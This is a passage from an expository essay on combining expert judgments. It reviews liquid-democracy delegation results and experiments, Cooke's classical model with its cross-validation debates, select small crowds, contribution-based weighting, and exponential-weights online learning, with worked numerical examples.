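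The theorem shows that the loss persists in large groups, but it can still be small. If the delegates are right 80% of the time, the loss is 20 percentage points with one delegate and 0.8 points with three.

As a remedy, Kahng and colleagues also propose a central system that limits how many votes any one person can hold. It has both properties if no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong and the limit rises with the number of voters, but more slowly than the square root of its logarithm. For a million voters that square root is only about 3.7, so the limit is strict.

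Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reply that the impossibility result depends on unrealistic networks. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone else, since people often know of experts they have never met. They analyse three patterns of behaviour:

- People delegate with a fixed probability, and only to someone better informed.
- Less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegate at random.
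- People delegate with a fixed probability and are more likely to choose a competent delegate.

In all three patterns, delegation improves on direct voting in some large groups, and its losses elsewhere shrink towards zero as the group grows. Votes don't become concentrated in a few people because some voters always keep their own vote and the rest delegate to many different people. In the second and third patterns, the largest number of votes one person holds grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the group's size.

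Both results can be correct, because they describe different networks. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos (2026), in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, find that theoretical models of liquid democracy differ considerably in how they represent delegation. For a real group, what matters is how many independent voters remain after delegation. Votes can pile up on one person in practice, as they did on the Pirate Party's professor, even when members are free to choose anyone.

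A newer objection to delegation is that the delegates may all be wrong at the same time. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) considers votes that are delegated before a public report, such as a security audit, appears and cast afterwards. Suppose two thirds of a large group are right 60% of the time whatever the report contains. The rest are right 90% of the time if the report is accurate and 40% if it is misleading. If both kinds of report are equally likely, the second group is right 65% of the time on average and looks like the better choice. But if everyone else delegates to them, the group will almost always be wrong when the report is misleading, and so about half the time overall. With direct voting, the correct answer would get about 53% of the votes even after a misleading report, so a large enough group would almost always be right.

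Gilbert and colleagues' safest rule is to delegate only to people who are better by some margin after either kind of report, but there may be few such people.

### Two experiments with delegated votes

In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2024) tested whether people delegate as sparingly as they should. In the first experiment, 150 participants, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes contained a prize. In each round, each participant received a message recommending one box and learned the probability that it was correct. That probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Groups of 5 had one expert and groups of 15 had three. In some rounds, non-experts could vote themselves or pass their vote to a randomly chosen expert. In other rounds, they could abstain instead of delegating.

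Not everyone should delegate, even though no one's message was more reliable than an expert's. Suppose a non-expert in a group of 5 is deciding whether to delegate, and the other three non-experts are each right 60% of the time. If those three vote, his choice matters only when he and two of them oppose the expert and the third supports her. One of the two cancels out the third, leaving the expert's weight of 0.85 against 0.41 plus his own, so he should delegate if he is right less than 61% of the time. If one of the three has already delegated, his choice matters only when he and both of the remaining two oppose the expert. Their combined weight is 0.81 plus his own, so he should delegate only if he is right less than 51% of the time.

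The more others delegate, the less reason each person has to do so. Mooers and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, in which nobody could improve the group's chances by changing only their own strategy.

| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy of majority voting | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Predicted accuracy with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
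| Predicted accuracy if only the experts vote | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| Non-experts should delegate if their accuracy is below | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Average cut-off that participants used | 60.4% | 61.4% |

Even perfect delegation would have raised accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. In groups of 15, the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong cut-off was more than six times the largest possible gain.

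Participants delegated two to three times as often as predicted, and their groups did worse than majority voting would have. In groups of 15, the shortfall was 2.7% of majority voting's accuracy, close to what the model predicts for the cut-off participants used. The result for groups of 5 is partly due to bad luck, because the experts' messages were correct only 66.7% of the time and the other messages were more accurate than expected.

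Delegation and majority voting usually led to the same decision, so the experiment offers few cases for comparing them. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling the participants, and looked at cases where the two methods led to different decisions. Majority voting was right more often than delegation in 85% of the simulations for groups of 5 and in 67% for groups of 15, though the second figure is fairly weak evidence on its own.

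The other experiment produced stronger evidence. Mooers and colleagues recruited 550 people online and showed them 300 moving dots for one second. A few of the dots moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which direction. Nobody knew their exact chance of being right. The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members, and the experts were the 20% of each group who had been most accurate in the previous 40 tasks.

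Accuracy rose from about 65% in groups of 5 to between 90% and 95% in the group of 125, depending on the voting method. Majority voting was the most accurate at every size, abstention was a close second and delegation was last. In the simulations, majority voting beat delegation 87% of the time for groups of 5, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for the group of 125.

Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. In groups of 5 and 15, they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%, and everyone else was right 58% of the time. An expert who is right 71% of the time deserves 2.8 times the weight of someone who is right 58% of the time. At 63%, she deserves only 1.6 times the weight, so two ordinary members together outweigh her. Mooers and colleagues suggest that participants overlooked how much luck had helped the top scorers in the earlier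 tasks.

In the online groups of 5, people delegated more than twice as often as they abstained. Overrating the experts doesn't explain this difference, which remained after Mooers and colleagues accounted for people's beliefs about accuracy. They suspect that people compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. Abstaining is less risky because it increases the influence of everyone who still votes, not only the experts.

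People may behave differently outside experiments. According to PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, voters in blockchain organisations delegate only 17% of voting power, and much of that share goes to a few people. These delegates take part in only about a third of votes, so much of the delegated power goes unused.

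## Weighting experts by tested calibration and precision

The experts in earlier sections gave a single number or a vote, without saying how sure they were. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the 1980s, experts give a range for each answer. An analyst then weights the experts by how reliable and how narrow their ranges were on test questions. Governments and research institutes have used the method to assess nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and sea level rise, where the true values may stay unknown for decades.

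### From percentiles to weights

The experts answer two kinds of questions. Target questions are the ones the group needs answered, and calibration questions are ones from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a food safety study in which one calibration question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentile. If the percentiles are right, the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5th, a 5% chance of being above the 95th, and an equal chance of being on either side of the median. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the expert's 90% interval.

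Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where they should. The percentiles divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the actual shares over M calibration questions are s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates

2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

The score is the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation with ten questions, as Hanea and Nane (2021) show in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

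Informativeness measures how far the expert's distribution is from treating every value in a plausible range as equally likely. If the four parts take up shares r₁ to r₄ of that range, the information score for a question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

The analyst averages it over the calibration questions and multiplies the average by statistical accuracy. The weights are proportional to the products.

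Suppose three experts, D, E and F, answer ten calibration questions about percentages, and each expert's intervals are always about as wide as in the table.

| Expert | Typical percentiles | True values in the four parts | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| E | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
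| F | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

E's narrower intervals make up for lower statistical accuracy, so D and E get equal weights. F is overconfident. Six of the ten true values fell outside F's 90% intervals, and no realistic information score could make up for that.

The last step is to average the experts' probability distributions with these weights. If D gives percentiles of 20, 40 and 60 for a target question and E gives 50, 60 and 70, the pooled distribution has percentiles of about 21, 53 and 70. These are global weights, which are the same for every question. Analysts more often use item weights, which replace the average information score with the score on the question at hand, so an expert who gives an unusually narrow range gets more weight for that question.

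The difference in statistical accuracy between D and E is less meaningful than it looks. Hanea and Nane use the same two sets of counts for a pair of experts who gave identical percentiles except for four medians, which one expert got exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as below it, so those four perfect estimates reduced that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated and warn against reading much into such differences, but the weights are still proportional to the scores.

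### How the cut-off turns weighting into delegation

The model gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. To find the best cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's score in turn, scores each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the pool with the highest product. With D, E and F, the candidates are all three experts, D and E, or D alone. If D alone scores highest, D's distribution becomes the group's answer to every target question, and D is a fixed representative.

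This can happen even though D and E had equal weights. Suppose the intervals of the pool of D and E contain all ten true values, with five above its medians and five below. The pool's statistical accuracy is then 0.55, because 90% intervals should miss about one value in ten. To beat D's product of 0.46, the pool needs an information score above 0.83. A pool's information score can't exceed the weighted average of its members' scores, here 0.85, and it falls when they disagree. The analyst will therefore delegate to D unless D and E agree almost perfectly. If one true value had been below the pool's interval and another above it, the pool's statistical accuracy would have been 0.83, and it would have needed an information score of only 0.55.

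Delegation is common in practice. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the scores for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. In 14 of them, the globally weighted pool has the same scores as the best single expert, so one person had all the weight. With item weights, this happened in 12.

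Some of these choices look well founded. In a study of volcanic hazards on Tristan da Cunha, the chosen expert, one of 18, scored 0.99 for statistical accuracy on 17 questions, while the equally weighted pool scored 0.17. But in two other studies, the chosen experts scored only 0.03 and 0.04, so a test at the conventional 5% level would have rejected their percentiles as inaccurate.

Hanea and Nane argue that experts with zero weight still contribute to the pool, because these experts' percentiles help to set the plausible range for each question. When they removed one such expert from a study of ice sheets, the pool's statistical accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3. But the opinions of zero-weight experts about a target question have almost no effect on the answer.

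The choice of representative can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights in a 2018 ice sheet study with 20 experts, using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions out of 16. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 (no influence) to 1 (sole representative), depending on which three questions were left out.

### What the scores leave out

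Minimum-variance weights depend on how far each expert's estimates are from the truth and on how the experts' errors are correlated. The classical model doesn't score either of these. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues give an extreme case in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, where an expert's median is exactly right on nine of ten questions and the true value on the tenth is below the expert's 5th percentile. The counts in the four interquantile intervals are then 1, 9, 0 and 0, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.003. Minimum-variance weighting would probably give this expert most of the weight.

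The classical model counts where the true values fall relative to each expert's stated quantiles, rather than measuring how far off the estimates are, because calibration questions often have different units. Colson and Cooke ask how anyone could add an error of a billion colony-forming units of bacteria to an error of 25 micrograms of nitrogen per litre. Counting lets the analyst use questions on very different subjects, while error variances make sense only for comparable questions, such as annual revenue forecasts.

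The classical model also responds less to precision than inverse-variance weighting does. Suppose two experts have the same statistical accuracy and typical intervals of 30 to 70 and 40 to 60. If the intervals reflect their true errors, the first expert's standard deviation is twice the second's, and inverse-variance weights would be 0.2 and 0.8. The classical model's weights are 0.32 and 0.68. Overconfidence affects the model's weights far more than precision does, since D's statistical accuracy is over 400 times F's.

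Correlation between experts has no direct effect on the weights. If someone copied all of D's answers, D and the copy would each get as much weight as E, so D's views would count twice. The covariance-matrix formula would split one share between them. The search for a cut-off gives some protection, because a pool of people who make the same mistakes may score badly, but it can only remove the least statistically accurate experts. In a defence study described by Hanea and Nane, three experts tied for the best possible score on 13 questions, so no cut-off could separate them. Their pool scored worse than each of them alone. Removing one of the three, whose medians had a correlation of 0.55 with another's, restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation caused the problem but say that nobody yet knows which pattern of correlation is harmful.

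Newer data suggest that such dependence is normal. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and found where in each expert's distribution the true value fell. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If the experts' errors were equally correlated and all experts were equally precise, an average panel of 17 would provide as much information as fewer than two and a half independent experts. The correlation was much weaker for whether experts' 90% intervals contained the true value. In panels with low average statistical accuracy, the experts who agreed most with the others tended to be less accurate.

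### Tests on questions held back

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights had a higher product of calibration and precision scores than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and 3.4 times as high on average. This is weak evidence, because the analyst chose the weights and the cut-off to do well on the same questions. A proper test needs new questions, but the true answers to target questions rarely become known. Researchers therefore hold back some calibration questions, set the weights using the rest, and compare the pools on the questions they held back.

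Robert Clemen was the first to ask for such a test, in a 2008 comment on Cooke's method. He left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found no significant advantage for performance weights. Lin and Cheng (2009) extended this test in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. They concluded that earlier work might have overrated the method and asked whether the calibration questions were worth the effort. The table shows their results next to later ones and a test by Cooke, mostly as Colson and Cooke report them.

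| Test | Studies | Questions held back | Performance weights against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | one | ahead in 9 |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | one | no significant difference |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | half | ahead in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014 | 62 | every possible selection | ahead in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | a fifth | ahead in 26 |
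| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 | a fifth | ahead in 42 |

Cooke's main reply to the critics is that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, so the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who said 80% gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head reverses the weights, so the missing head also gets 32%. Over all ten tosses, the test makes the pool's likelihood look about a hundred times lower than with equal weights.

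The bias in this example is real. If the analyst applied those lopsided weights to ten new tosses, with five heads and five tails, the likelihood would be half that with equal weights. Holding back two questions at a time reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so the remaining bias may work against performance weights in the later tests too. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between the scores Lin and Cheng calculated and those from the method's standard software. They had checked their own code against that software.

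The later tests strongly favour performance weights. If the methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights being ahead in at least 26 of 33 studies would be about 0.001. The 49 studies include those 33, so if the earlier results didn't change, performance weights were ahead in all 16 added studies.

But these tests can reward overconfidence, which may explain part of performance weighting's lead. Most of that lead comes from narrower distributions, while statistical accuracy on the held-back questions is lower, averaging 0.43 in the 49 studies compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Many studies have only ten calibration questions, so the test uses two, which are too few to reveal much overconfidence. For example, an expert whose 90% intervals of 30 to 70 are exactly right has an average statistical accuracy of 0.56 on two-question tests. With an information score of 0.55, the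 average product is 0.31. If the expert narrows the intervals to about 37 to 63, so that they contain the truth only 70% of the time, average statistical accuracy falls to 0.40, but the information score rises to 0.94 and the average product to 0.38. With enough questions, the narrower intervals wouldn't score higher.

Lin and Cheng also found that both pools did significantly better than the best expert on held-back questions, which is direct evidence against delegation. The newer studies are more favorable to it. Performance weights beat equal weights on held-back questions in 13 of the 14 studies in which one expert had all the weight, and in 13 of the other 19. Across the 49 studies, the product for performance weights was 2.0 times that for equal weights where one expert had all the weight and 1.4 times elsewhere. Delegation therefore seems to work when one expert stands out, though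 the researchers identified those studies using all the calibration questions, including the ones they later held back. Colson and Cooke list cross-validation of the best expert as future work.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They created artificial experts by shuffling each panel's answers at random, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is good evidence that some people are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty. But equal weights can win on a short record even when experts differ, as in the forecast combination puzzle, so this result doesn't refute the assumption behind equal weighting, as Cooke and colleagues claim it does.

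Cooke invented the method and is an author of three of the four favourable tests in the table. Mazzuchi, an author of the fourth, later worked with him. The two sceptical tests came from outside this group. Cooke has made the data public, so others can repeat the analysis. However, a test with separately written code and more held-back questions would be more convincing than another update.

### How much point estimates improve

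The classical model doesn't reward medians for being close to the truth, but Cooke and colleagues report that it improves them too. They give gains of 65% for performance weights and 46% for equally weighted distributions, both compared with the plain average of the experts' medians. That average had 1.65 times the error of performance weights and 1.46 times the error of equally weighted distributions, so the errors fell by 39% and 32%. Performance weights therefore had an error only about 12% smaller than equally weighted distributions, on the same questions used to set the weights. An earlier version of the paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), gave gains of 58% and 29% over the same average.

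Eggstaff and colleagues tested medians on held-back questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are weaker evidence than their count suggests, because they reuse the same questions in many different splits.

The baseline does badly because a few very high estimates can dominate an average. On the ground beef question, the true number was 200. The medians of 48 experts averaged 533, while both pooled distributions had medians close to 200. In a simpler example from the 2019 version, two experts have medians of 1 and 9 and are each uncertain by a factor of three. The average of their medians is 5, but the median of their pooled distribution is 3. Taking the median of the experts' estimates would also limit the influence of extreme values, but Cooke and colleagues leave it out of their comparison.

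*Wisdom or Madness* uses the same baseline for its most striking numbers. By 2025 the database had grown to 107 panels, and Cooke used the 40 with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. On average, the mean of the experts' medians missed by 23,221 times the true value, while the most statistically accurate expert in each panel missed by 6.3 times. He advises people who want better forecasts to look for "better experts not bigger crowds".

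These averages can't support that advice. On one question with a very small true value, the averaged forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude, and that error alone is enough to produce the whole figure. Cooke shows that averages of such errors don't converge, because ever larger errors keep appearing. The errors also can't cancel out, since an estimate of a positive quantity can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount. He also chose each panel's most accurate expert using the same questions on which he then measured the error.

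Cooke contrasts these results with average errors from the 49 studies, which were 3.8 times the true value for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. Those studies used a different set of panels, so the averages don't show whether pooling beats the best expert. The geometric means of the errors in the 49 studies, which are much less sensitive to extreme errors, are closer together, at 0.43 for equal weights and 0.38 for performance weights.

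### Averaging percentiles instead of distributions

Many analysts average the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles instead of pooling their distributions. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, names the COVID-19 Forecast Hub as one user of this method. D answered 20, 40 and 60, and E answered 50, 60 and 70, so the averages are 35, 50 and 65. The resulting 90% interval is 30 points wide, compared with about 48 for the pooled distribution.

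Averaging percentiles gives a narrower interval because it ignores disagreement between experts. If one expert's interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. The variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows as their means move apart. Averaging percentiles never gives a variance larger than the average of the experts' variances.

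Cooke compared the methods on the calibration questions of the 49 studies.

| Method | Rejected as inaccurate at the 5% level | Average statistical accuracy | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged percentiles | 28 studies | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| Equally weighted distributions | 2 studies | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Performance-weighted distributions | 3 studies | 0.54 | 1.01 |

Performance weights had an unfair advantage because they were set on the same questions used to evaluate them. But neither of the other methods used the true answers, so the result for averaged percentiles is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence.

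Pooling distributions doesn't give the right width in general. Suppose two experts make independent errors with a variance of 1 and describe their uncertainty correctly. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution with a variance of 0.5, while averaging their percentiles gives a variance of 1 and pooling their distributions gives 1.5 on average. Both methods are underconfident, pooling more so. Pooling does well in the database because the extra width offsets the overconfidence of most experts there. A test at the 5% level would reject about three quarters of the 530 experts as inaccurate.

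Averaging percentiles is sensible for interpolation. For example, an analyst may want a distribution for the spread of a pollutant 15 kilometres from its source when experts have described it at 10 and 20 kilometres. Pooling those two distributions could produce more uncertainty at 15 kilometres than at 20, which makes no sense if uncertainty grows with distance.

### Whether calibration questions repay their cost

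Hemming and colleagues studied the gain when money is short. In their case study, 58 volunteers in eight groups answered 13 questions by email about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral a survey would find bleached. The researchers scored each group's pooled answers once the monitoring data arrived.

The median product was 0.14 for averaged percentiles and 0.41 for equally weighted distributions. With the best cut-off, performance weighting raised it to 0.50 using global weights and 0.60 using item weights. Statistical accuracy was about the same for equal and performance weights, but performance weights gave narrower intervals, by about 10% of the range of the experts' answers. Some groups' best estimates became worse than those of their median member. Hemming and colleagues set and tested the weights on the same 13 questions, so the gain on new questions would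 probably be smaller.

The researchers also had trouble finding questions that data would answer within three to six months, even for a reef that many people monitor. They leave it to whoever needs the estimates to decide whether the effort is worthwhile, and cite Great Lakes fisheries as a case where the value of the fish and the risk of lawsuits could justify it. A group with less at stake can still ask experts for percentiles and pool their distributions with equal weights, which requires no calibration questions. In Cooke and colleagues' comparison, equal pooling reduced error by 32% relative to averaging medians, compared with 39% for performance weights.

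## Small groups and weights chosen by track record

A group that can't test its members with calibration questions may still have their past forecasts. It can rank the members by past accuracy and take a simple average of the best k members' estimates, which avoids calculating a precise weight for everyone. Each chosen member then has a weight of 1/k and everyone else has 0. In a group of n people, k = 1 is delegation to one representative and k = n is equal weighting.

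### Averaging the best few

Mannes and colleagues call such a group, usually of three to six people, a small crowd. They tested the idea on two collections of data. The first has 40 sets of laboratory estimates, from nearly 1,400 participants, of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. The second has about 28,000 six-month-ahead forecasts of six US economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The researchers ranked the judges only on earlier questions, so the tests are out-of-sample. The table shows average absolute errors as a share of the average judge's error.

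| Rule | Laboratory, ranked on the last question | Laboratory, ranked on the whole record | Economists, ranked on the last survey | Economists, ranked on the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best past judge | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Small crowds, average for sizes 2 to 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Small crowds beat the best past judge by a wide margin in every column. Their advantage over the full crowd is much less certain, and only the difference in the third column is statistically significant. In the laboratory data, seven judges ranked on their whole record beat the full crowd, but no small crowd did so when the ranking used only the last question. Among the economists, three were enough to beat the full crowd when ranked on the last survey, and six when ranked on their whole record.

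The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), added simulations, extended the analysis to 90 data sets and concluded that a group of five judges works well in many settings. Other sizes can work too. Duke Fuqua reports that when Soll and his co-authors ranked the economists on their previous five quarters, the ten best were more accurate than the whole panel. Soll recommends the rule for people who could ask 30, 40 or even 100 judges, and a committee of six has less to gain from it.

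An example helps explain why the rule easily beats delegation but only sometimes beats the full crowd. Suppose ten judges share an error with variance 1, perhaps because they use the same data. Five add independent noise with variance 1, and the other five add independent noise with variance 4. The table shows the mean squared error for different probabilities that a judge chosen by track record is one of the better five.

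| Chance that a pick is one of the better five | One judge | Five judges | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 2.75 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

Five judges do far better than one even if the track record is useless, because averaging five estimates removes most of the noise. But they beat the average of all ten only if about 92% of the picks are right. The case for selection is stronger if the weaker judges make the same mistakes. If they all tend to guess one unit too high, the mean squared error of the full average rises to 1.50, while the average of four better judges and one weaker one has an error of 1.36.

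People often average a small group of experts when they can, but they make the group too small. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to forecast an interest rate in 24 periods by choosing among 11 economists. Students who could pick only one economist or the average of all 11 picked one economist 80% of the time. Students who could also average any subset did so 59% of the time, and their most common choice was a pair. Always averaging the two best economists from the previous period would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all 11, 0.47 for the best three and 0.46 for the best six. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 in every period.

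A short record can mislead a group about whom to include in a subset, just as it can mislead the group about finer weights. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, propose a test for whether a record is long enough. The test assumes that the plain average is better than the proposed weights. It searches for the most likely biases, variances and correlations under which that would be true, then calculates how surprising the observed record would be. The group abandons the plain average only if the record would be very surprising. In simulations with short records, the test made fewer mistakes than holding back some questions to compare the plain average with the proposed weights.

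### What the group loses without a forecaster

Ranking people by their own accuracy ignores whether they know anything that the others don't. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead score each forecaster by how much the group's accuracy changes when they leave her out. On a yes-or-no question, the group's score is

S = 100 − 100(1 − m)²,

where m is the average probability that the group gave to what actually happened. A group that always says 50% scores 75. A forecaster's contribution is S minus what the score would have been without her, averaged over the questions she answered. Forecasters with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their contributions.

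Suppose three forecasters always agree with one another and a fourth thinks differently. The group has answered three easy questions and one hard one.

| | Each of the three | The fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the actual outcome, easy questions | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to the actual outcome, hard question | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average individual score | 83.3 | 79.0 |
| Contribution to the group | −0.3 | +2.4 |

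The fourth forecaster has the worst individual score but the only positive contribution. Her uncertainty lowers the group's score by only three points on each easy question, and on the hard question she raises it from 36 to 54. Each of the other three adds little, because two others make the same forecasts. Budescu and Chen expected this pattern to matter because forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated, so questions that everybody gets right or wrong are little help in deciding whom to include.

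In the same example, the group can spare any one of the three similar forecasters, but the rule would drop all three and leave the fourth to decide alone, lowering the group's score from 85.6 to 79.0. This problem is less likely in a crowd of hundreds, although a large bloc of people who think alike could still cause it.

Budescu and Chen first tested the method on a public website where volunteers estimated the probability of current events. They used 104 events and the 420 people who had answered at least ten of them. When they calculated the weights for predicting an event, they left that event out.

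| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Plain average of forecasters with positive contributions | 86.5 |
| Plain average of all 420 | 83.7 |
| Weights from individual scores, best 220 forecasters | 80.1 |
| Weights from individual scores, all 420 | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. About 60% of that gain came from choosing whom to include and the rest from weighting those people unequally. Weights based on individual scores did six points worse than the plain average, but this result is harder to interpret. Weights simply proportional to past scores would be fairly close to equal and could hardly do that badly. The researchers probably used a steeper formula, and a milder one might have done better.

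The method also outscored the plain average across 90 new events, with weights updated each time an event was resolved. It scored 87.9, compared with 83.6 for the plain average, and did better on 71 of the events. Budescu and Chen report a 39% improvement, but the formula they give for the first test yields 26%. On economic questions, the method scored 78.6, compared with 83.7 for the plain average.

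Their other test used professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth in Europe from 1999 to 2011. Forecasters spread their probability over seven ranges, and treating all seven as equally likely would have scored 57.2. For inflation, the plain average scored 57.9 and contribution weights scored 61.0. A plain average of the six best contributors scored highest, at 62.6, but groups of fewer than three did worse than the plain average of everyone. The researchers chose six by trying every size on the same 12 years, so a group that had to choose its size in advance would probably have gained less. For growth, no method beat equal probabilities, because none of the forecasters had useful knowledge to combine.

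Some useful forecasters would have failed an individual test. Of 76 people with at least ten inflation forecasts, 15 scored below the equal-probability baseline on their own but still made positive contributions in 63% of periods. Several of them did well in some years and badly in others, which is a reason to keep updating the weights.

### Learning after every question

The simplest way to update is to use the estimate of whoever has the smallest total error so far, a rule called follow the leader. This delegates to one representative, who can change as the record grows. Mannes and colleagues tested a similar rule, which chose the judge who had done best over the whole past record. It did worse than the plain average in 27 of the 40 laboratory data sets and for all six economic indicators.

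In the worst case, following the leader is much worse than that. Suppose A gives every event a probability of 1 and B gives every event a probability of 0. The outcomes alternate between no and yes, starting with no, and the group follows A whenever the two are tied. A is wrong on the first question, so the group switches to B, who is wrong on the second. The two are tied again, so the group returns to A, who is wrong on the third. After 100 questions, each expert has been wrong 50 times and the group all 100 times.

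Any fixed rule for picking one expert from the record can leave the group with far more errors than its best member. If, on each of 100 questions, the expert picked from a group of ten is wrong and the other nine are right, the group makes 100 errors. Those errors are spread over ten people, so at least one of them has made no more than ten.

Exponential weights avoid the problem by shifting weight gradually. Everyone starts with a weight of 1/n. After each question, the group multiplies each expert's weight by

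e^(−η × squared error)

and rescales the weights to add up to one. The number η sets the speed of learning. If all estimates and true values lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, η = 1/2 is a convenient choice. Suppose two experts with equal weights give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, so that the group says 0.65. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36. The group multiplies their weights by 0.995 and 0.835, which gives 0.54 and 0.46 after rescaling. Ten such questions in a row would raise the better expert's weight to 0.85.

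However the outcomes fall, the group's total squared error L then satisfies

L ≤ L* + 2 ln n,

where L* is the total squared error of the expert who turns out to be best. The proof is short. Let x be an estimate and y the true value. For η = 1/2, the function e^(−η(x − y)²) curves downwards when both are between 0 and 1, so its value at the weighted average is at least the weighted average of its values at the experts' estimates. That second quantity is exactly the factor by which the sum of the weights shrinks on that question before rescaling. Multiplying over all questions shows that e^(−ηL) is at least as large as the sum of the weights would be if the group had never rescaled them. This sum includes the best expert's own weight, (1/n)e^(−ηL*). Taking logarithms gives L ≤ L* + (ln n)/η, and η is 1/2.

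Dividing by the number of questions, T, shows that the average shortfall against the best expert is at most 2 ln n / T. With ten experts, this bound is 0.046 after 100 questions and 0.0046 after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if experts are biased, their errors are correlated or their abilities change. In the example with A and B, exponential weights give a total squared error of about 32 after 100 questions, compared with 50 for either expert and 100 for following the leader.

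A group that insists on using one person can choose that person at random, using the exponential weights as probabilities. With a suitable η, its expected total shortfall is at most √(T ln n / 2). For ten experts and 1,000 questions, this bound is 34, compared with 4.6 for the weighted average, so weighting has a much stronger guarantee than delegation.

However, the bound compares the group only with the best single expert. In the example, a plain average would have had a total squared error of 25, less than the 32 for exponential weights. If one expert is consistently more accurate than the rest, exponential weights eventually give that expert nearly all the weight. The group is then effectively delegating, and it loses the accuracy that minimum-variance weights would gain from the other experts. If the group enters the plain average as an additional expert, it can never do much worse than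 the plain average either. With ten experts, this raises the allowance only from 4.6 to 4.8.

The guarantee is also of little use when forecasts are infrequent. For Michigan's three agencies, the bound after 20 annual forecasts would be 0.11 per question, on a scale where the largest possible squared error is 1. If the agencies usually miss by less than a tenth of the largest possible error, their squared errors are usually below 0.01, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

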